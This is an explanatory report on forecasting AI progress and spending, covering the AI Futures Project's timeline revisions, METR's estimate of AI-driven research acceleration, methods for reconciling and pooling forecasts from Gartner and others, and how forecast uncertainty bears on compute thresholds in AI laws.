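The AI Futures Project made many changes in its August 2026 update, but its forecast dates became only slightly earlier. Nearly all the changes were to the model, and some offset each other. The update added two ways to estimate when an automated coder will arrive, one based on AI's effect on programmers' productivity and the other on revenue. It also accounted for the time needed to retrain an AI after each improvement in methods, which slowed the later stages of the forecast, while new evidence about AI's research judgment had the opposite effect.

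In August, the project also changed what it was forecasting. Its dates now assume that AI develops as fast as technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. Some members had already been forecasting on that basis, although the published documents implied that the forecasts allowed for a slowdown. Earlier dates from members who had allowed for government action are therefore not directly comparable with the new ones.

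### Scaling a scenario by the observed pace

The project also updates by comparing events with *AI 2027* itself. Its members work out how fast events are moving relative to the scenario, then stretch the rest of the scenario to match:

new date = start + (scenario date − start) / pace

The estimated pace was about 65% in April 2026 and 70–90% in August, depending on the measures and the averaging. A pace of 75% would bring the automated coder in mid-2027, and 60% would bring it in early 2028. Both dates are consistent with a scenario in which it arrives around the end of 2026 at a 100% pace. For the August range, the same formula gives dates from early 2027 to late summer 2027.

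Changes in scoring may explain part of the apparent acceleration between April and August. In August the project dropped some older predictions about benchmarks and compute and began to score AI's effect on research separately for public and internal models. Nobody can tell how much of the acceleration was real without rescoring the April data by the August rules.

The method is appealing because it uses a detailed forecast and needs no new model, but it has the weakness of assuming one pace for everything. One objection, published in the newsletter Second Thoughts, was that the 65% figure mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data-center construction. AI's effect on the speed of research was at only 17% of the predicted level, and AI companies' revenue was at 80%. Using 17% as the pace in the formula gives an automated coder around 2035, while using 80% gives one in spring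 2027. One of the scenario's authors replied that revenue had since risen above the prediction.

An average is especially risky here because the measure that lagged was AI's contribution to research, which drives the later acceleration in *AI 2027*. If that contribution had stayed at a small fraction of the predicted level, the scenario would have fallen behind schedule even with plentiful data centers and strong revenue. The project explained that it had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began, so the low score partly reflected the lower starting estimate.

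The formula also assumes that the pace stays constant. After 16 months at 75%, events are four months behind the scenario. If the pace then returns to 100%, the automated coder arrives about four months late, rather than the six or seven months the formula gives. If events overtake the scenario, the coder could arrive early.

### The update of November 2026

Three months later, the measure that had lagged furthest behind the scenario seemed to have moved ahead of it. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, a level that the scenario reaches five months later. Even in the most aggressive version of their August model, the chance of this was less than 4%.

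In August, Kokotajlo's median for a superhuman AI researcher was about the end of 2028. In November, all the authors thought it would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They name METR's report as the largest single influence, so most of this revision came from evidence. The report is also relevant to the largest change in the December 2025 revision, when the project lowered its estimate of how much AI would help with research before it could automate coding. That change accounted for two of the five years of delay and may have been an overcorrection.

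To update the model, Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026, which is a form of Bayesian updating. The remaining simulations gave a median of February 2027, while simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the model's dates became later, because the speed-up had to grow more slowly than in most of the simulations selected using the November figure alone.

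Filtering on 1.7 treats a rough estimate as exact. METR said it would not be surprised by an overall acceleration anywhere from 1.3x to 3x. Suppose that range covers 90% of the possibilities, and that the August model's central expectation was 1.2x, with a 4% chance of at least 1.7x. Weighting the two estimates by their precision then gives a speed-up from AI of about 1.4x, which is still faster than the model expected but a smaller change than filtering makes.

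Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that even the 80% attributed to AI is too high. It would make sense for Anthropic to give more productive researchers more computing power for experiments, and if that computing power grew at twice its trend, a model by Ryan Greenblatt implies that progress would be 1.24 times as fast. On a log scale, this would explain 31% of a doubling, more than METR left for all causes other than AI. Tadepalli also doubts the informal staff polls behind some estimates of AI's contribution, in which Anthropic's researchers reported working up to 12 times as fast with AI. He calculates that if AI made them even seven times as fast, the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its AI models. When OpenAI's researchers were asked what they would give up to keep using the latest models, their answers implied a speed-up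 of about 1.3x in their own work and only 1.10–1.12x in overall progress.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, makes nearly the opposite complaint in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He argues that many people who moved their dates in November were correcting an earlier failure to update, because the companies had been describing the acceleration for months. He still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. If he is right that forecasters had been reacting too slowly, Nordhaus's test should show a positive β. If people overreacted in November, as Tadepalli believes, part of the change should reverse and β should be negative.

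The project's history gives some sign that its forecasts react slowly to new information. Kokotajlo's AGI median moved earlier four times between 2018 and 2022, from about 2070 to 2027. It then moved later four times up to January 2026, and earlier again in April and November. Leaving out the small August change, seven of the nine revisions after the first went in the same direction as the one before. If the direction of each revision were random, at least seven would do so about 9% of the time, so the evidence is weak.

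Median forecasts of when AGI will arrive also tend to move later even when the forecaster has made no error. If AGI has a constant 10% chance of arriving each year, the median is always about six and a half years away, so the median date moves a year later for every year that passes without AGI. Tracking the probability that AGI arrives before a fixed date, such as the start of 2030, would be a better test of a forecaster, because a good forecaster should not expect that probability to rise or fall on average.

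## Reconciling forecasts that disagree

Two forecasts of AI spending can differ by trillions of dollars even after a forecaster matches their definitions. It is worth checking that each forecast is possible before choosing between them or averaging them, because some forecasts conflict with other figures from the same publisher.

### Do the figures fit together?

Some checks are simple arithmetic, since spending by company has to add up to the world total and yearly figures have to add up to the cumulative one. Other checks need a conversion factor. Companies spend money on chips, the chips use power, and the rent one company pays is revenue for another, so a forecast of any of these implies something about the rest.

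Gartner's forecasts of power and spending pass this kind of test. In June, Gartner (2026) expected the power demand of the world's data centers to rise from 132 gigawatts in 2026 to 290 in 2030, an increase of 158. In October it expected AI providers to invest $6 trillion over 2027–2030, according to IT-Online's *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment* (2026). The Goldman Sachs inputs for 2026 imply about $38 billion per gigawatt, chips included, so $6 trillion would pay for roughly 160 gigawatts. The two figures are less comparable than this close match suggests, since part of the money will replace worn-out chips and some of the new power will go to ordinary servers. But a much larger gap, such as spending that implied 400 gigawatts, would have meant that one of the two forecasts was wrong.

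A check like this can go wrong when two figures in gigawatts measure different things. Gartner also expects data centers to use 565 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2026, an average draw of about 64 gigawatts, which is about half of the 132 gigawatts. The larger figure is presumably the capacity that data centers need to have available. Comparing one firm's capacity with another firm's average draw would make their forecasts appear to differ by a factor of two even if they agreed.

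Gartner's forecast for rented compute is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's plan. In October, Gartner expected spending on AI-optimized cloud infrastructure to reach $174 billion in 2030. OpenAI's July plan implies that OpenAI alone would spend about $370 billion on compute that year, and it rents most of its chips. Either Gartner leaves out large contracts like OpenAI's, or it doesn't expect OpenAI to spend that much.

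In June, Gartner (2026) forecast that the "AI cloud market" would reach $267 billion by 2030, although that may cover more services than the October figure. It expected a fifth of this, about $53 billion, to go to neoclouds, which are cloud companies built specifically for AI and similar work. Two neoclouds, CoreWeave and Nebius, planned capital expenditure of $65 billion in 2026 alone. If both figures are right, many neoclouds are in financial trouble. Gartner also expects more than 80% of all neoclouds to stop operating independently by 2030.

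### Company plans and chip supply

A bottom-up forecast adds up individual plans, while a top-down forecast starts from the total, such as the number of chips that factories can make. Suppose three companies plan to buy 5, 3 and 2 million AI chips next year, but chipmakers will probably deliver only 8 million. The plans then exceed the likely supply by 2 million.

The forecaster should look for double counting before cutting any company's plan. If company C will run 1 million of its chips in company A's data centers, both companies may have counted them, in which case the real shortfall is only 1 million chips. Buyers who expect a shortage may also order more than they need.

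If the whole gap remains, the simplest repair is to cut every plan by 20%. This treats the plans as equally uncertain and the supply estimate as exact. A better method spreads the gap according to the uncertainty of each figure, measured by its variance (the square of its typical error):

adjustment = gap × variance of that figure / sum of all the variances

| Millions of chips | Forecast | Typical error | Equal cuts | Weighted by uncertainty |
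|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 5.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| Company B | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| Company C | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Supply | 8.0 | 0.5 | 8.0 | 8.3 |

Company A takes most of the cut because its plan is the least certain. The supply estimate rises slightly, since such large orders are some evidence that factories will find a way to produce more. If supply has a hard limit, such as a packaging plant that takes two years to build, the supply estimate's typical error is close to zero and the whole gap comes out of the companies' plans.

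The formula assumes the errors are independent. If all three companies based their plans on the same forecast of AI demand, the plans are probably too high together and should receive an even larger share of the correction.

It is safer to reconcile forecasts in chips than in dollars, because in a shortage companies may spend their whole budgets and still get a fifth fewer chips than they planned.

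### Gartner's revenue gap

In October 2026 Gartner estimated that data-center owners would need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover announced capital spending and financing costs and earn a 12% return on their investment. It expects no more than $3.6 trillion of AI revenue to reach them.

Three assumptions therefore can't all hold: that companies spend about $7 trillion over 2026–2030, that $3.6 trillion of revenue reaches the owners, and that the owners earn 12% by 2030.

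| Assumption given up | What has to happen instead |
|---|---|
| Companies spend $7 trillion | Spending falls to about $500 billion a year from 2027, half its 2026 level |
| $3.6 trillion of revenue reaches the owners | They receive 2.4 times as much |
| Owners earn 12% by 2030 | They earn less, or earn it later |

People who trust the spending plans and expect investors to insist on a 12% return must also forecast much more revenue. ITPro's *Data centre and cloud shares slide amid AI gloom* gives annualized revenue of about $50 billion for OpenAI and a forecast of over $100 billion for Anthropic by the end of 2026. Starting from a combined $150 billion, their revenue would have to grow about 2.8x a year to total $8.5 trillion over the next four years, and they would have to pass all of it on to data-center owners. By the end of 2030, their revenue would be almost $9 trillion a year, around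 7% of today's world GDP. Revenue from other AI products would reduce the growth required.

Asianet Newsable's *Gartner Warns $3.5 Trillion AI Investments In Jeopardy* presents the slowdown in Anthropic's quarterly growth, from 140% to 45%, as support for Gartner's warning. But 45% a quarter still compounds to 4.4x a year. Anthropic's growth could slow much more and stay above 2.8x a year, though that would be hard to sustain for four years.

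Gartner itself doesn't expect owners to reach the 12% return before the end of 2032, and it thinks the hyperscalers' other businesses could support the investment for years. SiliconANGLE's *AI factories face a long payback period but trillions in upside* (2025) forecast a similar pattern a year earlier, with nearly $4 trillion of capital spending against just under $2 trillion of revenue by 2030, and annual revenue catching up around 2032. Gartner's spending and revenue figures are both nearly twice as large, but the ratio between them is about the same.

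The size of the gap also depends on when owners must recover their money. If spending grows 17% a year from $1 trillion in 2026, it totals $7 trillion by 2030. Adding a 12% yearly return on equipment that lasts five years brings the total to $8.3 trillion, close to Gartner's figure. So Gartner seems to assume owners must recover the full cost of all their equipment by the end of 2030, including chips bought that year.

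On the same assumptions, the owners would still have equipment worth $3.9 trillion on their books at the end of 2030. If revenue through 2030 has to cover only the equipment used up by then, plus the return, they need about $4.3 trillion, or $5.3 trillion if equipment lasts three years. Electricity and staff would add to both figures. The owners still fall short, but by much less than $4.9 trillion, as long as the newer equipment keeps earning revenue after 2030. Gartner's warning that more than $3.5 trillion of assets could face write-downs is mostly a warning that this equipment may not keep earning revenue.

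Other comparisons look worse partly because they count revenue at a different stage of the supply chain. Cooter (2026), in *AI datacenter capex will far exceed forecast revenue through 2030*, cites an estimate by the consultancy Bain that capital spending of $1.5 trillion a year by 2031 would require an AI services market of more than $6 trillion a year, or $4 of revenue for each dollar spent. Gartner's figures imply $1.20. But Bain counts what customers pay for AI, and much of that money never reaches data-center owners. UA.News' *Gartner forecasts $4.9 trillion gap in AI investment returns by 2030* reports Gartner's estimate that at most 30% of AI revenue will go toward chips and data centers. The two firms may largely agree, since 30% of Bain's $4 is $1.20.

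The investor David Cahn uses a rule that falls between them. According to Business Today's *AI's $600 billion dilemma*, he doubles NVIDIA's revenue to get the full cost of the data centers, then doubles it again to allow for the profit margins of companies that resell the compute. By this rule, NVIDIA's current data-center revenue of $430 billion a year requires about $1.7 trillion of AI revenue a year.

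People in the industry disagree about whether demand for compute exceeds supply today. John Lovelock, Gartner's chief forecaster, told CNBC in October that there was more compute capacity than demand, and that companies were giving much of it away in free products. Three months earlier, according to CFO Dive, Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, had said that demand still outpaced the company's investment. Both could be right if Ashkenazi was counting free use as demand and Lovelock was counting only paid use. The rise in chip rental prices during 2026 supports Ashkenazi's view for now, but developers spending investors' money can push up prices as easily as those with paying customers.

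CoreWeave's defense has the same weakness. Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS, IREN Stocks Tumble* reports the view of CoreWeave's chief executive that the company's backlog of deals more than covers its debt. The backlog is worth that much only if the customers can pay, and AI developers' ability to pay depends on the revenue that Gartner doubts.

### Pooling the forecasts

If several forecasts pass these checks and still differ, a forecaster can pool them by combining them into one with a stated rule. The choice of rule can matter as much as the choice of forecasts. For example, the arithmetic mean of $1 trillion and $9 trillion is $5 trillion. Their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is $3 trillion, which is three times the lower forecast and a third of the higher one.

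The geometric mean usually suits compute and spending better than the arithmetic mean, because forecasts of them tend to be off by a multiple rather than a fixed amount. It also gives both forecasts' growth rates equal weight. If two forecasts start at the same level and one grows 1.2x a year while the other grows 1.5x, their geometric mean grows 1.34x every year. Their arithmetic mean grows faster each year because the higher forecast makes up more and more of it, and after 20 years the lower forecast contributes only about 1%. The arithmetic mean is still the right choice for someone who needs an expected total in dollars and thinks the two forecasts are equally likely to be correct.

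Combining probabilities raises a similar problem. If one person gives a 1% chance that a training run will cost $100 billion by some date and another gives 30%, the arithmetic mean is 15.5%, while the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to about 6%. The arithmetic mean makes sense if one of them has the right model and nobody knows which. The geometric mean of odds gives more weight to extreme probabilities, which is reasonable only if the person who said 1% had good grounds for that confidence.

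When each forecast comes with a range, a mixture keeps more of the information. The forecaster gives each forecast a weight, such as 50% each, and adds up the weighted probabilities. If the forecasts of $1 trillion and $9 trillion are each typically off by a factor of 1.5, the mixture has two peaks with very little probability between them. Its median is $3 trillion, but the chance of an outcome between $2 trillion and $4.5 trillion is only about 4%, so publishing just the median would highlight an unlikely outcome.

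### Forecasts that share a base

Pooling reduces error only to the extent that the forecasts have different errors. If n forecasts are equally uncertain and each pair of errors has correlation r, their average is as accurate as the average of this many independent forecasts:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If forecasts have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, ten of them are worth 1.8 independent ones. Adding more helps very little, since even a thousand would be worth just under two.

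Forecasts of data-center spending are probably highly correlated. Software Strategies Blog lists several increases from 2026. Dell'Oro's forecast of capital expenditure in 2030 nearly doubled after January, Gartner raised its 2030 figure for data-center systems by 58% in one quarter, and IDC's forecast for 2029 rose from $758 billion to $1.08 trillion in nine months. Dell'Oro's Baron Fung cited higher guidance from the hyperscalers as one reason for its increase. If the other firms also relied on that guidance, a forecaster who treated the three increases as independent confirmations would be counting the same company announcements several times.

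Forecasts of AI progress also often rely on the same data. Ramez Naam points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that many well-known charts predicting a rapid takeoff use METR's time horizon or the data behind it. He argues that internal data from OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real work than those charts suggest, and that at OpenAI the gap widened from June to October. If he is right, forecasts based on the time horizon will all tend to predict progress too early.

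Since November, many forecasts have also depended on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Zvi lists the AI Futures Project and the researcher Paul Christiano among those who reconsidered their dates after it appeared. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outside readers have to rely on METR's judgment of it. METR says that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations. When ten people revise their forecasts after reading the same report, their revisions add little evidence beyond the report itself, unless they also have evidence of their own.

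### Three methods with one person's inputs

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project began combining three methods of forecasting when an automated coder will arrive. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, use each method to estimate how much effective compute such an AI needs:

- coding time horizon, the length of coding task that AI can complete
- coding speed-up, how much faster AI makes software engineers at AI companies
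- revenue, how much the leading developer would be earning when it reached this point

Each author assigns weights to the methods, and the model mixes the results accordingly. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him basically the same answer, which made him slightly more confident.

The speed-up method shows how much freedom the inputs allow. In its simple version, the speed-up minus one grows exponentially, so AI that makes engineers twice as fast counts as 1 and AI that makes them 20 times as fast counts as 19:

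time remaining = doubling time × log₂((required speed-up − 1) / (present speed-up − 1))

| Present speed-up | Doubling time | Required speed-up | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | May 2028 |
| 4x | 3.5 months | 20x | May 2027 |
| 1.7x | 5 months | 32x | November 2028 |
| 1.04x | 5 months | 20x | April 2030 |

The top row uses Kokotajlo's best guesses, and the others use figures that he or his co-authors considered. The 4x comes from an internal survey at Anthropic, and the 3.5-month doubling time comes from its trend, corrected for one unusually strong model. The 1.7x is Ryan Greenblatt's estimate for AI research labor as a whole. The required speed-up of 32x comes from the full model. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x, from a METR study, as roughly a lower bound. The dates span three years, so someone who already expected an automated coder in 2028 could easily have reached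 that date again.

Kokotajlo says he guessed the inputs before anyone calculated the results. He therefore couldn't have adjusted them until the methods agreed, but he may still have sensed which inputs fit his existing view. Lifland and colleagues admit they could have been biased this way without noticing. Lifland had also seen results from the simple speed-up model before choosing his own inputs for it.

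The same person chooses the inputs for all three methods, and the methods also share a growth model. Each method estimates only the compute requirement. The shared model then projects how fast effective compute will grow, so an error in that growth rate moves all three dates in the same direction. The methods' data probably overlap too, because a coding tool that saves engineers more time should also earn more revenue.

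If the correlation between the three methods' errors is 0.7, which is a guess, together they provide about as much information as 1.25 independent methods. Averaging them would make the typical error about 11% smaller than that of a single method, compared with 42% if their errors were independent. Kokotajlo's small increase in confidence is therefore about as much as the agreement can justify.

Halstead made the opposite adjustment. With his inputs, the model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He lowered these to 60% and 80% because the model could be wrong in ways he hadn't thought of. Mixing methods can't account for a mistake they all share, so forecasters have to adjust for it outside the model.

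A shared mistake may already have appeared. If METR's November estimate is right, AI was speeding up research far more than the August model predicted, whichever author's inputs it used. A better test of independence would be to have a different person choose each method's inputs without seeing anyone else's. Agreement among the three methods would then be considerably stronger evidence.

### When averaging is wrong

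Pooling makes sense when each forecast is an imperfect estimate of the same thing, but not when the forecasts describe different scenarios. This was also the main objection to Cotra's averaging of biological anchors. Gartner's spending path reaches almost $2 trillion in 2030. If investors insist on their 12% return and revenue stays low, spending that year might be closer to $500 billion. The arithmetic mean is about $1.25 trillion and the geometric mean is $1 trillion, but neither scenario gives any reason to expect spending near those levels.

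In a case like this, the forecaster should keep both scenarios, give each a probability, and work out spending, revenue, prices and power demand separately for each. Averaging the inputs can produce a combination that would not occur in either scenario, such as boom-level spending with slump-level chip prices. Combining a spending forecast from one source with an economic forecast from another can create the same problem. Unless investors lose a lot of money, $2 trillion of AI investment in 2030 is hard to reconcile with Acemoglu's estimate of a 0.7% productivity gain over ten years.

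Keeping the scenarios separate also makes it easier to see which new figures would favor each one. Revenue growth at OpenAI and Anthropic is probably the most useful, followed by chip rental prices and the number of neoclouds that fail. Forecasts of available compute should differ less between scenarios than forecasts of spending, because chips still work after their owners write them down, and a bankrupt neocloud's chips will probably go to someone who can afford to run them.

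## Deciding how much confidence a safety plan can place in a forecast

A safety plan commits staff, money and legal powers before anyone knows which scenario will come true. The weight it can place on a forecast depends on how far ahead the forecast extends and how serious a mistake would be.

### An error range that widens with the horizon

Most forecasts of AI compute extend a past trend, so a planner can learn from how accurate such forecasts have been for other technologies. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected yearly costs for 66 technologies and products, from transistors to Japanese beer, and kept the 53 that had clearly become cheaper. For each of a series of past dates, they fitted a trend to the previous few years and compared its forecast with later costs. They made about 6,400 such forecasts, looking up to 20 years ahead.

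In their model, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock, and later years don't undo the shock. If a forecaster estimates the constant from m years of data, the error t years ahead has

error variance = s² × (t + t²/m)

Here s is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, in natural logarithms. The t in the brackets comes from the accumulation of shocks, which would happen even if the forecaster knew the true growth rate. The t²/m comes from estimating that rate from limited data. Once the forecast horizon is longer than the period the data cover, estimating the growth rate adds more error than the shocks do.

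Suppose s is 0.5 and m is 10. At five years the variance is 0.25 × (5 + 2.5) = 1.9, so one standard deviation is 1.37, or a factor of about 4. The actual figure could easily be four times the forecast or a quarter of it. At fifteen years the variance is 0.25 × (15 + 22.5) = 9.4, so one standard deviation is a factor of about 21.

An s of 0.5 means that growth in a single year typically differs from the trend by a factor of 1.65. In Farmer and Lafond's data, that falls between memory chips (0.38) and DNA sequencing (0.83). Faster-improving technologies tended to be noisier, so 0.5 is a reasonable guess for AI compute. Chip price-performance alone moves in jumps. Epoch AI found that it barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

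| Horizon | One standard deviation, independent shocks | One standard deviation, shocks that carry over |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.7x | 1.7x |
| 5 years | 3.9x | 5.9x |
| 10 years | 9.4x | 20x |
| 15 years | 21x | 60x |
| 20 years | 48x | 180x |

The last column is probably safer. Farmer and Lafond found that actual squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce, and they matched the record well by assuming that 63% of each shock carries over into the next year's growth. Even these ranges leave out about a third of outcomes. Estimating s from the same ten years adds error, which raises the factor of 21 to about 32.

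The formula assumes that the underlying growth rate and the size of the shocks never change. If the growth rate does change, the error in a forecast based on the old rate multiplies every year by the ratio between the two rates. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about 6x a year in 2023 but has grown only 2.5x a year since. A forecast that extended the 2023 rate would be 2.4 times too high after one year and 80 times too high after five. Under the formula, an 80-fold miss at five years is more than three standard deviations out and should almost never happen.

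Some of the 53 technologies did change trend, but Farmer and Lafond concluded that such breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. Their sample leaves out technologies that failed to improve. Their conclusion is reassuring for chip prices but less so for compute spending, which cannot outgrow the economy for long. The spending trend is certain to break at some unknown date. A forecaster of spending should therefore calculate one range for a continuing trend and another for a slowdown, because readers could not tell why a single range covering both was so wide.

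Averaging a time trend with a learning curve doesn't narrow the range much either. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two methods nearly always miss in the same direction and by similar amounts.

The range is much narrower when expressed in years. If compute grows 4x a year and the dangerous level is 1,000 times today's, the central forecast is that compute will reach it in five years. With independent shocks, the chance of reaching it is about 12% within four years and 95% within seven. So while fast growth lasts, noise around the trend moves the date by only a year or two. Uncertainty about the dangerous level moves it more, since a 100-fold error in that level shifts the date by over three years even at 4x growth.

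### How far off growth forecasts have been

Economists have forecast long-run growth for decades, mostly too optimistically. In *The Growth Forecast Puzzle*, Kose, Ohnsorge and Sugawara (2019) checked surveys of professional forecasters in 38 countries that produce about 90% of world GDP. Forecasts made ten years ahead were too high for every year from 2008 to 2018 except 2010, by 1.2 percentage points on average. Those made three years ahead were too high by 0.7 points. If growth falls 1.2 points short every year for a decade, output is about 11% below the forecast by the end.

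The Swiss think tank Avenir Suisse found a similar error in forecasts of the level of output. It extended the International Monetary Fund's April 2008 forecasts, which ended in 2013, and world GDP in 2021 was 20% lower than this extension implied.

Both comparisons cover the years after the 2008 financial crisis. Nearly every forecaster failed to predict that crisis, so the comparisons are closer to evidence of one large error than of many separate ones. But the crisis does not fully explain the optimism. Unassuming Economist's *The accuracy of long-term growth forecasts by economics researchers* describes ten-year forecasts that Japanese economists made in 2006 and 2007, which were too high even with the crisis years excluded, and even when the forecasters specialized in economic growth.

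Lunsford and West (2021) tested forecast ranges instead of central figures in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*. Using data for 17 countries, in most cases starting in the 1870s, they built ranges for average growth in GDP per person that should have contained the actual figure 68% of the time. They repeated the test for each country with five models and two ways of choosing the data.

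| Horizon | Outcomes inside the range, median test | Tests within 10 points of the intended 68% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 72% | 58% |
| 25 years | 74% | 31% |
| 50 years | 57% | 19% |

The ranges were about right on average for forecasts of up to 25 years, but they were often much too wide or too narrow for individual countries. A century of data contains only nine separate ten-year periods, three 25-year periods and one 50-year period, so nobody can properly check a 50-year range for a single country.

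Over longer horizons, small differences in growth rates compound into large differences in output. *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth* (Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus, 2018) estimates that world output per person will grow 2.1% a year from 2010 to 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. Growth rates within one standard deviation of that estimate put output per person in 2100 at 2.4 to 17 times its 2010 level. *An Econometric Model of International Long-Run Growth Dynamics* narrows such ranges by combining data from many countries, but its 100-year forecasts remain very uncertain.

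For an AI safety plan, the most useful number here is the usual ten-year forecast error of 1.2 points. In Wachter and Wachter's moderate scenario, AI adds 0.8 points a year to growth, which is less than that error. If growth comes in a point above forecast, the cause may not be AI, and if growth matches the forecast, AI may be offsetting a weakness elsewhere. A plan that waits for AI's effect to appear in GDP data would probably react late.

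However, the optimism of past forecasts is no reason to subtract 1.2 points from a forecast for an economy with transformative AI. No such technology existed in the years these tests covered, and Kose and colleagues suggest that forecasters may be unable to project the effects of major technological change because it is rare.

### Compute thresholds as a test case

A decision's horizon is the time needed to carry it out plus the time until someone can change it. A regulator who can revise a rule every year needs a forecast that holds for about a year, and the formula above gives an error of 1.7x over that period. If lawmakers write a figure into a statute and leave it for ten years, the error is 9x to 20x.

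Some AI laws set compute thresholds at a specific number of FLOP. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, California, New York and Illinois use 10^26. The training compute of frontier models grows 5x a year, so raising a threshold tenfold offsets only 17 months of growth.

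How many staff a regulator needs depends on how many models exceed its compute threshold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the size of the largest training run and assumes that other notable models will be distributed below it in the same proportions as in the past. Its median case extends recent trends to a $200 billion cluster in 2030. In the conservative case, investment stalls at $30 billion and only three models a year come within a factor of ten of the largest. The aggressive case has a $1 trillion cluster and 56 models a year in that range. Epoch AI first assumed larger clusters in the median and aggressive cases but reduced them because the combined training runs would have needed too much electricity.

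Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, start from total AI compute instead. They assume that this grows 4.1x a year, that developers use 30–40% of it to train models they release, and that the largest model takes 5–50% of that share.

| Total models above 10^26 FLOP | Start of 2026 | Start of 2027 | Start of 2028 | End of 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, conservative | – | about 10 | – | – | 61 |
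| Epoch AI, median | 10 | 30 | 80 | – | 235 |
| Epoch AI, aggressive | – | 80 | – | – | 528 |
| Kumar and Manning, median | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 | – |
| Kumar and Manning, 90% range | 3–11 | 12–38 | 27–81 | 45–148 | – |

The median forecasts from Epoch AI and from Kumar and Manning are close for 2026 and 2027, but Epoch AI's is 1.7 times as high by the start of 2028. The early agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because both forecasts rely on Epoch AI's database of notable models. Kumar and Manning report that their ranges would have contained the actual counts for 2020–2023, but they had fitted their forecasting model to data from those years.

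In Epoch AI's aggressive case, the largest cluster in 2030 costs 33 times as much as in its conservative case, but the number of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP is only nine times as high. By then 10^26 FLOP is an ordinary amount of training compute, so that number depends more on how many models developers release than on the size of the largest one. The size of the largest model matters again at 10^28 FLOP, and the first model that large appears in 2027, 2028 or 2029, depending on the case.

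### Counts to date

Epoch AI lists 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP and released by about mid-2025, and it could not rule out another 22. Kumar and Manning's median forecast rises from 23 models at the end of 2024 to 45 at the end of 2025, so 33 is almost exactly on their path.

The record at 10^26 is less clear. The same list has only two models above that level, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative. Epoch AI puts a third, Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26. In July 2026 Mondaq wrote that only a handful of models exceeded 10^26. Both median forecasts implied well over ten by then.

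Probably more than a handful of models exceed 10^26 FLOP. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, from December 2026, associates leading models with roughly 10^27 FLOP. In past years, typically between 7 and 19 new models came within a factor of ten of the largest. If the same pattern holds with the largest at 10^27, that many new models would exceed 10^26. Developers now publish few details of their training, so outsiders miss many models. A regulator therefore can't rely on public lists to count the models its threshold covers, and needs developers to report them.

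The number of developers may matter more than the number of models. In *AI Act Documents*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, drafters of the EU's code of practice say they wrote its safety chapter for about 5–15 providers and doubt that a fixed threshold of 10^25 will keep the number in that range. Epoch AI's 33 models came from 12 developers, so the count was already near the top of the range in mid-2025, although some of the 12 may not offer their models in Europe. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the European Commission to update the threshold, but that the Commission had not committed to doing so.

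California reduces its dependence on the compute forecast by adding a revenue test to its compute threshold. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), the heaviest duties apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. As computation gets cheaper, small companies will pass the threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but they won't have to meet those duties until their revenue also exceeds $500 million.

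### Fixed and moving thresholds

Kumar and Manning also consider a moving threshold, which covers every new model within a factor of ten of the largest to date. Their median forecast is 14–16 such models a year from 2025 to 2028, whereas under the fixed threshold of 10^26 the median rises from 7 new models in 2025 to 34 in 2028.

This steadiness makes staffing easier to plan, but only the median is steady. For 2028, the 90% range for the moving threshold is 7 to 35 models, a fivefold spread, compared with about threefold for the total above the fixed threshold. Epoch AI's cases for 2030 also vary widely, from 3 to 56 models near the frontier. The moving threshold helps mainly by keeping the numbers small, which limits how short of staff a regulator could be.

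A single large model can also shift a moving threshold suddenly. The largest model on Epoch AI's list from before 2025 was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If the threshold had been a tenth of the largest model's training compute, Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, would have raised it ninefold, and a new model trained with as much compute as GPT-4o would then have been exempt. Developers need to know the rules before they start training, so Kumar and Manning suggest fixing the threshold for three months at a time.

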